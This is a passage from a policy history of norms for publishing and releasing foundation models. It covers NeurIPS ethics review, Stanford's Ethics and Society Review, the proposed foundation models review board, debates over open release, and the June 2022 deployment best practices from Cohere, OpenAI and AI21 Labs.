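Some authors denied that their work could do any harm. Others argued that theirs was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it only improved an existing capability. The Partnership's idea of proportionality encourages the same excuse, which nearly every author can use because nearly every paper improves on an earlier one.

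Authors also wrote more about positive impacts than negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word, but Nanayakkara and colleagues also found more emphasis on benefits when they read the statements. One cause may be habit, because researchers also write about "broader impacts" in grant applications, where funders mostly want to hear about benefits.

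OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the paper won one of the conference's Best Paper awards. Authors could therefore write long, frank statements without being penalized, at least when the paper was as strong as this one.

Ashurst and colleagues thought a single year, with so little guidance, was not enough to judge the requirement. The research also covers only what authors wrote and what they thought of writing it, so it doesn't show whether anyone dropped a project or held back code because of the requirement.

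### The checklist and the ethics review of 2021

The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. In March 2021 the next programme chairs replaced it with a list of questions about reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). They said authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. One of the chairs, Percy Liang, helped to propose Stanford's review board for foundation models a year later. That proposal drew partly on schemes like these.

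Every author had to complete the checklist, but could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection for it. The chairs told reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms. Authors could now discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine to make room. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that nothing stopped authors from filling the extra page with something else, such as another experiment.

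The ethics review continued on a much larger scale in 2021. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, who organised it, report the results in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and this time sent them flagged papers even if they were unlikely to be accepted, because they wanted every author to benefit from the advice. They described the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

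Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers were accepted on condition that their authors fix an ethical problem, and all eight were eventually included. The chairs rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. Another was rejected, partly on ethical grounds, from a new track for datasets that the organisers had at first left out of the process.

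Several of the recurring problems were relevant to foundation models. The organisers list text and image generators that could produce realistic fake content, and attacks on deployed systems that researchers published without adequately warning the affected organisation. The ethics reviewers usually asked only for more discussion in the paper. In some cases they recommended further steps, such as limiting the distribution of data or code, so a conference could try to influence what authors released.

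Choosing which papers needed ethics review proved harder than reviewing them. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees assess the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers, but whether a paper faced ethics review still depended largely on who read it. Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked how the results were presented. Others missed obvious cases, and late in the process the chairs had to search the submissions for keywords to find papers that generated faces and voices or used datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

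The ethics reviewers often disagreed with one another as well. The organisers' percentages imply that when two of them read the same paper, both saw no ethical issue about 35% of the time, and they disagreed on whether there was one about 26% of the time. The checklist may have made their work harder. Without a separate section on impact, they often had to read the whole paper to tell whether its authors had considered the risks.

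Ethics reviewers read 250 papers in 2021, up from 13 in 2020, while rejections in the main programme fell from four to one. One would expect this of a process meant to educate, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hoped the conference would stop dangerous work. The problems may have been fixable, reviewers may have missed the serious ones, or the chairs may have been reluctant to reject papers.

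### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In recent years, including 2025 and 2026, NeurIPS has expected authors to follow its checklist and a Code of Ethics. It adopted the code in April 2023 after trying a provisional version the year before. The ethics review has also had to handle a growing number of submissions. NeurIPS counted 474 flagged papers in 2022 (4.4% of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.8%). By 2025 the main programme alone had 21,575 submissions, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

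NeurIPS (2026), in its handbook for the main track, still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. Reviewers can flag possible violations of the code. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors may respond. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science is. The listed penalties for violating the code also include revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' employers. NeurIPS (2026), in its call for ethics reviewers, says that when it has rejected papers on these grounds, it has given the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

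Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Authors who release their work should also provide what outsiders need to scrutinise it, such as a model's weights. These two provisions conflict for a dangerous model, because the safeguards may stop working once outsiders have the weights. The code does not specify which provision takes priority.

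### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The NeurIPS rule applies when the research is already finished, whereas funders can review a project before work begins. Prunkl and colleagues identify this as one of the main differences between the two. They also describe an early attempt to use funding in this way, which required nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, none mentioned future effects on society, and some said afterwards that they had felt they lacked the expertise. The applicants who looked beyond such minor matters had brought in specialists from other fields.

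Stanford's Ethics and Society Review supplied those specialists. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe its first year in *ESR* (2021). They created the panel because institutional review boards, which protect human subjects, often decline to consider how an AI system might affect everyone else. The panel worked with a Stanford institute that ran two grant competitions, one for a few large projects and one for many smaller "seed" projects.

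1. Applicants submitted a statement with their proposal. They described the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then set out principles for reducing those risks and explained how their own design applied them.
2. The institute judged the proposals on merit and passed the ones it wanted to fund to the panel.
3. At least two members of the panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They scored their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. Members came from departments as varied as computer science, anthropology, medicine and philosophy.
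4. The panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. It cleared some proposals straight away and asked the other applicants to respond to its comments, by email or in a meeting, for as many rounds as necessary.
5. The panel sent its recommendation to the institute, which then released the money. The panel could advise against funding a project, but the institute kept the final decision.

In early rounds, applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues began to require a plan for dealing with it. This is why applicants must include principles and design choices in the first step.

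One seed project aimed to detect stress in people at work. The applicants acknowledged that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use such a tool for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which features of the design would protect people. The applicants described how they would protect their data, but did not address what would happen once a company sold the technology. After further discussion, they agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The commitment was real but modest, because it relied on later developers reading the papers and choosing to copy the protections.

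The panel could also be lenient. Another team planned to build models for analysing satellite and other remote-sensing data, and suggested that authoritarian states already had the means to build their own. The panellists objected that merely naming the possibility of malicious use did nothing to prevent it. They proposed further steps, but cleared the project without asking for a reply.

### The first year's results

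The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six large and 35 seed. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%). Three seed proposals went through several rounds. In the end the panel supported every project. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, it raised ethical issues that the applicants had not mentioned, which is a fairly strong argument for having outsiders read applicants' ethics statements.

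Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said that the process had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All respondents were willing to go through it again, but 37% of those whose proposals had passed first time would do so only if the institute required it, so many of them would probably have skipped a voluntary review.

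The interviews suggest that the review had a more limited influence. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was considering changing its central research question from well-being in buildings to privacy. Six others had barely started their projects and expected the review to shape the work later. The most common complaint was that the process offered too little help. One medical researcher said that the hard part was deciding how much a particular ethical concern mattered, and that the panel had not helped with this.

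These answers are encouraging, but they come from a sample likely to favour the review. Everyone surveyed had passed it, and a few had applied to the programme because it included one. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of the researchers' earlier thinking about ethics, so they could not measure how much the review had changed their thinking.

Stanford kept the scheme after its first year, and its Institute for Human-Centered AI continued to ask grant applicants for an ethics and society statement.

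### Why neither scheme reached model release

Both schemes did better than the Partnership's recommendations on the first three tests of a binding norm. Their procedural duties were clear. NeurIPS papers had to include the checklist, and Stanford applicants had to answer the panel to receive funding. The standard for an adequate answer was much less clear, particularly at NeurIPS, where trained reviewers disagreed so often that authors could hardly have predicted the verdict.

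At both NeurIPS and Stanford, people other than the researchers did the ethics review. Stanford's panel was more thorough because it read every proposal the institute wanted to fund, while the NeurIPS ethics reviewers mostly saw papers that other reviewers had flagged. But Stanford's panellists were judging colleagues at their own university, so the scheme kept their first comments anonymous to protect working relationships.

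Researchers who did not comply might lose a publication or a grant. NeurIPS rarely imposed such a penalty and Stanford's panel never had to in its first year, but the possibility of a penalty can still influence researchers. The stress-detection team, for example, had a good reason to keep answering the panel's questions because its grant depended on it.

Both schemes failed the fourth test, coverage. They applied to everyone who submitted a paper or sought a grant, including people who thought the exercise pointless, but a developer can release a model without doing either. GPT-3 is the clearest case, because OpenAI was already offering access to it months before NeurIPS published the paper. If the conference had rejected the paper on ethical grounds, OpenAI would have lost a prestigious publication and a prize, but its customers could have kept using the model.

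According to Ashurst and colleagues, about 38% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one author from industry, and 13% listed a Google affiliation. This participation gave the conference some influence over company researchers who wanted to publish, but none over a company's decision to launch a product. Even for papers, the conference's review often comes after the work is public, because authors are allowed to post it online beforehand.

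Stanford's panel had even less contact with the largest models, because the companies that built them did not need its grants. It also made its decision before the research began, when there was no model to test and the researchers might not yet know what they wanted to release. The panel planned to review each project again in its annual report to the funder, but by then the institute would already have paid out the money.

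## Stanford's 2022 proposal for a foundation models review board

On 17 May 2022, four researchers at Stanford proposed a review board that would deal directly with companies whose models were beyond the reach of conferences and grant panels. Percy Liang, a computer scientist, directed the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and Rishi Bommasani was a student there. Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich were philosophers. The board would bring developers and outsiders together to consider which researchers should get access to a model and on what terms. The four hoped its decisions would lead to common norms for release.

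In the centre's first report, Bommasani and colleagues had already argued that funders, conferences and the sites that host models would have to build norms into their own requirements. The board was an attempt to give norms for releasing models similar institutional backing.

### Why developers should not decide alone

Liang and colleagues gave two reasons why developers should not set their release policies independently. The first was that one developer could cause great harm by releasing an unsafe model. They accepted that the models of 2022 might not be risky enough to justify limits on fairly open release, but progress was too fast for anyone to be confident about the next ones.

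The other reason was that developers could learn from each other. If one company discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice, it can warn the others, who would otherwise find out only after their own users had been harmed. Liang and colleagues thought more collaboration and transparency would also ease the problem the Partnership on AI had described, in which a company that takes time over safety falls behind its competitors.

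These reasons call for different remedies. Preventing a reckless release requires somebody with the power to stop it, whereas companies could share lessons about harms at a regular meeting. The board that Liang and colleagues described is much more like such a meeting than a body with the power to stop releases.

A month later, on the CS224U Podcast (2022), hosted by his Stanford colleague Chris Potts, Liang put the argument in terms of legitimacy. He objected to each organisation making release decisions by itself when the results affected everyone, and not necessarily to any individual decision. He compared this with climate change, where people share the consequences of what others do. On this view, even a developer that chose the right policy would have chosen it for other people without asking them.

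The proposal covered only access for outside researchers. It excluded products, as well as tests in which a developer lets ordinary users try a model. This made the board easier to design, because researchers can describe in writing what they want to do with a model, while asking a million customers to do the same would be impractical. But it left out the releases that would soon matter most to the public. Even a fully working board would have had no say in OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT as a public service in November 2022.

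### Four questions about a release

Liang and colleagues divided the decision about release into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how. People often discuss release more simply, as a choice along a single scale from closed to open.

In Stanford's 2022 proposal, a direct asset is anything that gives access to an existing model, and an indirect asset is anything that helps people build a new one. Direct assets come in three main forms.

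| Direct asset | What the researcher can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the developer's staff | Ask the developer to run a test and send back the results | Slow, and useless for research that depends on trying one thing after another |
| API | Query the model directly, while the developer monitors use | Too limited for some work, such as inventing new ways to fine-tune a model |
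| Weights | Study and alter the model itself | The researcher could put the model to other uses, even if the terms forbid it |

A developer can also combine these forms by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting researchers work on them there. The researchers get most of what they need, including the hardware, and the developer can watch what they do. This option is important for the board because it offers a compromise in what would otherwise be the hardest cases.

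Liang and colleagues considered computing time a particularly important indirect asset. Researchers who want to know how a model's training data affects its behaviour may have to retrain it without some of the data, and few universities can afford to do that with a large model.

The proposal divided possible recipients into three rings: colleagues the developer already knows and trusts in the innermost ring, people who apply through a public call in the middle, and the general public on the outside. Trust falls as the rings widen, but the range of perspectives grows. Including strangers is useful because a developer's trusted colleagues are likely to share its blind spots. The board was meant for applicants in the middle ring.

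Under the proposal, a developer should release a model in stages, each of which either adds more assets or gives more people access. It should move to the next stage only when certain conditions hold. For instance, before the model is opened to the public, there should be some time for analysis and the model should pass a safety standard. The existence of similar models elsewhere could also affect the timing.

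The proposal would have improved on the staged release of GPT-2, in which OpenAI decided the timing as it went along. But Liang and colleagues named neither a waiting period nor a standard, and no standard existed for them to borrow. As Liang told the CS224U Podcast, other industries require products to pass safety tests before deployment, but large language models had no such requirement.

Under the proposal, developers should maintain a released model as they would maintain software. Researchers should be able to report failures and biases publicly, much as programmers report bugs, and developers should tell users when they change or retire a model. Bommasani and colleagues had complained in 2021 that people who adapted a model and found problems had no automatic way to tell its developer. Notice of changes also matters for science, because a researcher can't reproduce an earlier result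 on a model that the developer has quietly replaced.

The four questions are useful even without a board. By answering them, two people who disagree about whether to "release" a model might find that they agree on giving twenty researchers access to its weights on a company server after the safety tests are finished.

### The board's procedure

Liang and colleagues set out five steps:

1. A developer posts a call for proposals. It describes the models on offer and the research it considers most important.
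2. A researcher submits a proposal with the goals of the project, the kind of access it needs, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal and deliberates. It may ask the researcher for more information.
4. The board makes a recommendation, and the developer then decides whether to approve, reject or defer the proposal.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher access.

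The first step resembled Microsoft's existing program for academics who wanted to use its Turing models. The later steps borrowed from conference reviewing and from Stanford's Ethics and Society Review.

A proposal would run only two or three pages. Applicants would state how much computing they needed, describe possible harms, and ideally include results from a smaller model. They would also say whether they had sent the same proposal to another developer, so that reviewers could coordinate.

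At least three board members, including the developer, would review each proposal for its scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement, perhaps giving priority to research on safety and bias. The reviewers could question the applicant and negotiate over access. The board's chairs would then summarise the reviews and make the recommendation.

Liang and colleagues thought the proposal's main advantage was its specificity. It's easier to decide whether a particular researcher should have one kind of access to one model this year than to decide in general who should have access to powerful models. Norms would develop from many such decisions, roughly as common law develops from court cases.

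To work like a court, the board would also have needed to publish its reasons, follow its earlier decisions and issue rulings that developers couldn't ignore. Liang and colleagues recommended transparency by default, with confidentiality only for compelling reasons, but they let the board decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and names. Nothing would have obliged one developer to follow a precedent set by another.

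The Stanford researchers said the board's members should understand both the technology and its social effects, and should come from universities, industry and civil society. They warned that if developers dominated the board, the public wouldn't trust it, "and rightfully so", but that if it excluded them, it might have little influence and lose touch with how companies work. They called for a balance but didn't specify how many seats each group should have or who would appoint the first members, both of which would have been contentious.

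### A request for a closed model's weights

Suppose a company offers its largest model only through an API, and a researcher at a small university wants the weights to study memorisation. A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it can reproduce it word for word, which is a problem if the passage includes somebody's phone number. The researcher can detect memorised passages through the API, but needs the weights to find out where the model stores them and whether they can be removed without damaging the rest of the model.

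The company can deny access at the outset by not listing the model in a call for proposals. The researcher then has nothing to apply for, and the board has nothing to review. In this example, the company does list the model and mentions privacy as a topic of interest.

The researcher writes three pages, including results from an open model with 20 billion parameters that show the method works. In the ethics statement, the researcher admits that the project might uncover private details and promises to report them to the company and keep them out of the published paper.

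Three members of the board read the proposal. A computer scientist from another university likes it. A privacy lawyer from a charity asks how long the researcher will keep the private details, and the researcher agrees to delete them after a month. The company's reviewer worries that the weights might leak. The company's staff could run the tests instead, but the researcher objects that each test will depend on the result of the last, and that waiting a week for every answer would make the project impossible. The reviewers agree that the researcher should have access to the weights on the company's own servers, and the chairs recommend approval on those terms.

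At this point the researcher could decline, perhaps because working on the company's servers would let the company see embarrassing results early. The outside reviewers could also have recommended rejection, but their recommendation is only advice, and the company could have handed over the weights anyway.

The company makes the final decision. If it refuses after the board recommends approval, everyone can see the disagreement, which might be embarrassing, especially if it happens repeatedly. However, the company can say that its security team found a problem, which outsiders will struggle to check. It can also avoid most public disagreements by raising its objections during the review or by listing only models that it doesn't mind sharing.

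Liang and colleagues also expected reviewers to sometimes bring up information that would change the developer's mind. That seems plausible. In the invented case, the company's reviewer might have rejected the request outright if nobody had suggested using the company's servers. A board like this could therefore help when a developer is willing to share its model but nervous about it, though it would do little when a developer doesn't want outsiders looking at its model.

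*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), which cites the Stanford post, points out that whoever controls access to a model can in effect veto outside scrutiny of it. The paper argues that developers must give up some control over who examines a model, who pays the examiners, what questions they ask, what access they get, and what happens to the results. Under the Stanford design, researchers would choose their own questions, although the developer's call for proposals would steer them, and the developer would still control access. The proposal didn't say whether the developer could ask to see a paper before publication. The 2023 paper recommends that governments require developers to give qualified outsiders access, which would remove the veto that the Stanford board left in place.

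### Reviewers, leaks and money

Liang and colleagues didn't estimate the board's workload, but a rough guess is possible. If six developers each receive 50 proposals a year and each proposal gets three reviewers, the board must produce 900 reviews. If the developers write 300 of them, outside members write the other 600. At three hours per review, including discussion, they spend 1,800 hours a year. A volunteer who gives 30 hours a year can write ten reviews, so the board needs about 60 outside members, plus some chairs.

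That's a large committee but not an absurd one, since NeurIPS had recruited more ethics reviewers than that in 2021.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is the number of proposals. Meta ran its own scheme for OPT-175B and received more than 4,500 requests in under three months. With the same three reviewers per proposal and three hours per review, those requests alone would have taken outside reviewers 27,000 hours, the annual contribution of 900 volunteers. In early 2023 Meta gave 4,000 outside researchers access to its next language model, LLaMA, and soon had over 100,000 requests, The New York Times (2023) reported. Many of these people were probably just curious, and having to write a three-page proposal would have put them off. It would also have put off some good researchers with no experience of writing proposals.

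LLaMA is a warning about weights as well. Within days of the release, somebody posted the model on the message board 4chan. A review board can't do much about this if it approves thousands of people, however carefully it reads their proposals. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and about 98% with 4,000. Real recipients aren't independent and nobody knows the true value of *p*, but the number of recipients clearly matters a great deal. The board's slow, case-by-case procedure would have kept that number low. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would have helped more, since recipients would never have had a copy to leak.

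The proposal also did not specify a host or a source of funding. Someone would have to recruit the sixty volunteers, assign them proposals and chase late reviews, and a developer would reasonably want to know who was handling its confidential information. CRFM was the obvious candidate, but when Potts asked on the CS224U Podcast whether the centre might act as an independent auditor of models, Liang said it had no staff for this, although it could build up the capacity.

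CRFM would also have had a conflict of interest. In *Year in Review 2022*, Wornow, Bhaskhar and colleagues (2023) thank Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere, among others, for supporting the centre with money, computing or API credits. Potts had raised a similar worry on the podcast, that Stanford's students often go on to work for these companies. Liang replied that the question was on his mind, and that the centre would tell a company about a problem privately before criticising it in public. That policy is sensible for a research centre, but a board that ruled on its own funders' models would have needed a stricter one.

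### The case for release without gatekeepers

Some developers thought that researchers shouldn't have to ask permission at all, and EleutherAI had already argued this. Its first argument, that safety researchers needed the weights, applies most clearly to interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Since GPT-3 existed and had caused no catastrophe, EleutherAI thought there was an opportunity to study models of that size before truly dangerous ones arrived. Biderman, who helped to lead EleutherAI, later said in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI that the group's founders felt the decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research on what such models can do, where they fail and how they are biased.

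A review board could meet part of this demand by giving researchers model weights. But it would probably have suited professors better than EleutherAI's members. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. Probably few of them could have passed a review of scientific merit, with preliminary results, before they had started. EleutherAI's record is good evidence that a board would have excluded some useful people who would have been hard to identify in advance.

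EleutherAI also argued that restricting access to models would mostly inconvenience people who were never going to do much harm. It guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the damage, and that well-funded actors could build a model themselves. According to its post, OpenAI had estimated that it was about six months ahead of replications at best. But EleutherAI offered no data for its percentages, and its argument depends on the most dangerous people having the money to build their own model. That may be true of a government that runs disinformation campaigns, but not of most stalkers or small-time fraudsters, who will use whatever they can download for free.

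Its third argument was that language models, which it called "Photoshop for text", were only the latest tool for deceiving people, and that troll farms and recommendation algorithms were more serious threats. It argued that society should study these attacks and build defences, which would be harder if few people could examine the models.

Solaiman also objects that when a developer decides who gets access to a model, it makes critical decisions on everyone's behalf, which concentrates power in organisations that already have a lot of it. The Stanford board would have softened this objection by exposing the developer to other opinions, but the developer would still have decided who got access.

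AI researchers often speak of "democratising" AI when they mean making it available to everyone. Liang and colleagues argued that democracy is a way of making collective decisions through fair procedures. On this view, the people affected by a release should have some say in it, and open release by a group of volunteers gives them no more say than secrecy at a large company.

This is a good argument against a developer deciding alone what to release, and it applies to EleutherAI, which had set its own limit (no model of truly unprecedented size). Phang and colleagues accept that not everything should be public, and rely on their community's norms to handle the exceptions. EleutherAI and the Stanford researchers therefore agreed that somebody would eventually have to withhold something, but disagreed about how soon, and about whether a developer could be trusted to recognise when that point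 had come.

The democratic argument is weaker for this board, because nobody would have elected its members and the developer could overrule them. A member from civil society might have represented people affected by a model, but would have had no power over the decision. Calling this democracy would be an exaggeration, although it would have been more democratic than what most developers did at the time.

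### What became of the board

There is no public record of the board being convened or reviewing any proposals, and no developer appears to have published a direct reply to the post in 2022.

The developers knew about the proposal. Liang and colleagues thanked Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Susan Zhang of Meta, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, among others, for commenting on a draft. Commenting did not necessarily mean supporting the proposal, and none of their organisations publicly offered a model for the board to start with.

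The board's proponents promoted the idea for a few weeks. In *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview published on 22 June by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Reich presented the board as a chance to create norms before a scandal forced the field to do so. He didn't think norms would be enough by themselves, and also wanted outside regulation, including agencies that could audit algorithms. But on 30 June, Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022) mentioned the proposal only briefly and described benchmarking as the centre's current focus.

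In February 2023, Wornow and colleagues, including Liang, wrote a long account of CRFM's work in 2022. It mentions articles in favour of community norms for release, but no review board, board members or proposals. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the board had not been set up, since CRFM would surely have mentioned the first review board for foundation models. The same month, Solaiman credited the Stanford post with making space for discussion, and wrote that the field still had "no standards body or default convener".

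The centre spent its time on a benchmark called HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which tested 30 models in 42 scenarios and measured bias, toxicity and robustness as well as accuracy. Some of the models were closed, so HELM did part of the board's intended job by letting independent researchers examine models they couldn't download. It was also much easier to organise, because a developer only had to give access to one group at Stanford, and didn't have to join a committee or explain its refusals. But HELM had no authority over release. Liang told the CS224U Podcast that the centre wouldn't certify models that did well, and he said little about how developers should use the results in release decisions.

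Developers continued to design their own procedures. At an autumn 2023 workshop in which CRFM took part, a speaker from Meta described how the company had attacked its Llama 2 model to find weaknesses and had published a guide to responsible use (Stanford CRFM, *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, 2023). These were reasonable precautions, but Meta had chosen them itself, a practice the Stanford researchers had wanted to change.

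### From access to transparency

CRFM's later projects required less of developers. *Ecosystem Graphs*, from March 2023, documents how datasets, models and products depend on one another. It shows, for example, that developers as different as Meta, Microsoft, EleutherAI and Yandex had all used a dataset called the Pile, so a flaw in it could affect models from all of them. The project was a response to companies putting models into products everywhere while the public knew less and less about how those models had been built.

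That October, Bommasani, Liang and others published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which cites the 2022 post and scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. A developer has to volunteer for a review board, but anyone can score a company on what it has published, without its consent. A low score is embarrassing in much the same way as a visible refusal to follow the board's advice would have been.

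The index also measures transparency, which helps people judge a release but doesn't replace that judgment. A developer could get a high score for a dangerous model by documenting it thoroughly.

CRFM eventually set up a board, but its role was to advise on the index. Stanford HAI lists its members as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the legal scholar Daniel Ho, the philosopher Danielle Allen and the economist Daron Acemoglu, with Rumman Chowdhury as chair. All came from outside the big developers, which was possible partly because the board did not distribute models and so didn't need the developers' cooperation.

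In *Transparency for Foundation Models*, Liang proposed a more democratic way to decide which values a model should follow, and argued that what matters is the "integrity and legitimacy of the process". He had made much the same argument about release in 2022.

### The argument from marginal risk

Liang's views on release shifted in emphasis during 2023. In March he took a position close to his 2022 one, telling the podcast No Priors that opening up current models might be all right, but that people might have to think more carefully about future ones. In December he, Bommasani and eight others published *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a brief for policymakers. It urged governments to be cautious about rules with unintended consequences, and to consult the developers of open models before acting.

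By autumn 2024 Liang went further, saying in Air Street Press' *Percy Liang on truly open AI* that openness was essential for safety and that there was no trade-off between the two. He said researchers had used the weights of Meta's Llama models for safety work that might not have happened otherwise. He considered closed models less secure than they looked, because testers routinely got round their safeguards within hours. He also saw little compelling evidence that open models increased the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse.

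Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which also cites the Stanford post, applies this concept to open models. Suppose that fraudsters trick 1,000 people a year with emails written by hand or with older tools, and that an open model would raise the number to 1,050. The model's marginal risk is 50 victims a year, because the other 1,000 would have been tricked without it.

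This is the right comparison for judging a single release, and it corrects a fault in discussions that list everything bad a model could do without asking whether a search engine could do it too. It works less well for a series of releases, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each add 5% to the number of victims, the total rises from 1,000 to about 1,630, although no single release looks very harmful. A board that watched the whole series might notice this increase, which a developer considering only its own model might miss.

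Liang's positions in 2022 and 2024 differ mainly in how he handled missing evidence. In 2022 he and his colleagues allowed that releasing every model might be acceptable at the time, but they argued that the field needed a process in place beforehand because nobody could forecast the effects of future models. In 2024 he wanted policy to follow the evidence, and there was little evidence of added harm, though he said that people should keep monitoring the risk because it could change.

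Because developers can't recall open weights, evidence found after a release can inform only later decisions. But waiting for proof of safety would keep almost everything closed, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe. A sensible compromise is to test for marginal risk before release with outsiders involved, which requires something like the process the Stanford researchers proposed. Liang's judgement about the evidence also applied to the models of 2024, and later models need a new assessment. By then he had co-founded Together AI, which builds infrastructure for open models, so he had a commercial interest in the answer, though that doesn't determine whether his arguments are sound.

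### Whom the board could have bound

The board's procedure was clearer than anything the Partnership on AI had recommended. One could easily check whether a developer had posted a call, whether three people had reviewed a proposal, and whether the developer had followed their advice. But developers had no duty to post a call. Stanford's proposal also set no standard for a good decision, because the board was supposed to develop one.

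People other than the developer would have reviewed researchers' proposals but not the developer's own decisions, which is probably the most serious flaw in the design. Liang and colleagues worried about a developer releasing something unsafe, yet their board would have spent its time examining the people who asked for access. The board might have learned a lot about a model by discussing what researchers could do with it, but it would never have considered whether the developer should have built the model, sold it or opened it to the public.

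A researcher who failed the review could lose access, but the only penalty for a developer that ignored the board was that people would know. This might have mattered to a company that cared about its reputation among researchers, whom the largest companies were competing to hire. Even so, a company could have avoided the penalty by withdrawing at any time, since the board would then have stopped advising it.

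The proposed board's clearest weakness was its coverage. It could have dealt only with developers that volunteered, and these were likely to be the careful ones. It would have had no role when a developer posted its weights publicly, because anyone could download them without the board's help. A few weeks after the proposal, a YouTuber trained a language model on hateful posts from 4chan and released it without asking anyone. Liang and Reich responded with an open letter.

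## The joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, June 2022

On 2 June 2022, sixteen days after the Stanford proposal, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, recommended seven practices to anyone developing or deploying such models. They wrote about what a company should do once paying customers are using its model, whereas the Partnership on AI and the Stanford researchers had left products out of their proposals. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) contains the full text, which is about a page long. The companies called it "preliminary" and promised to update it.

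### Three sellers of API access

All three companies kept the weights of their largest models private and charged customers to query the models through an API. OpenAI had dropped its waiting list in November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once (OpenAI, 2021). Cohere, a Canadian company, sold mainly to businesses. It later stressed in its *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that, unlike its rivals, it had not taken billions from a technology giant. AI21 Labs, based in Israel, sold access through a service called AI21 Studio.

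Much of the advice came from OpenAI's own experience. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in March 2022, described how the company reviewed customers' plans, limited their usage and tried out new uses with small groups. OpenAI said it was discussing these issues with other companies that deployed language models, and those talks may have led to the joint statement. It also thanked Percy Liang and Rosie Campbell, who had led the Partnership's white paper, for comments on the March post.

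### Rules for customers

Under the heading "Prohibit misuse", the companies recommended publishing terms of use that ban material harm, for instance through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The terms should name the fields where a language model needs extra scrutiny and forbid unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by race or another protected characteristic. This recommendation is easy to follow, and anyone can check whether a company has followed it by reading its terms. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that all 13 companies they scored had disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited; most of those companies had no part in the statement.

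Under the statement, companies were then to enforce their terms with tools such as rate limits (caps on how much a customer can generate in a given time), content filters, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity. Customers would notice an approval form or a rate limit, but outsiders could not tell how much misuse the monitoring caught. In March, OpenAI had reported stopping "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3, some of them to promote dubious medical products, but nobody outside the company could judge whether that was a good result without knowing how many others had succeeded.

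OpenAI soon gave up one of these tools. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from 25 October 2022 customers no longer had to wait for approval before launching an application, and from 9 November they no longer had to register it. OpenAI expected monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction", according to a notice that a customer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. That is plausible, since a spammer can describe an application innocently on a form. A forum member in another thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, called the October change "a sort of self-assessment".

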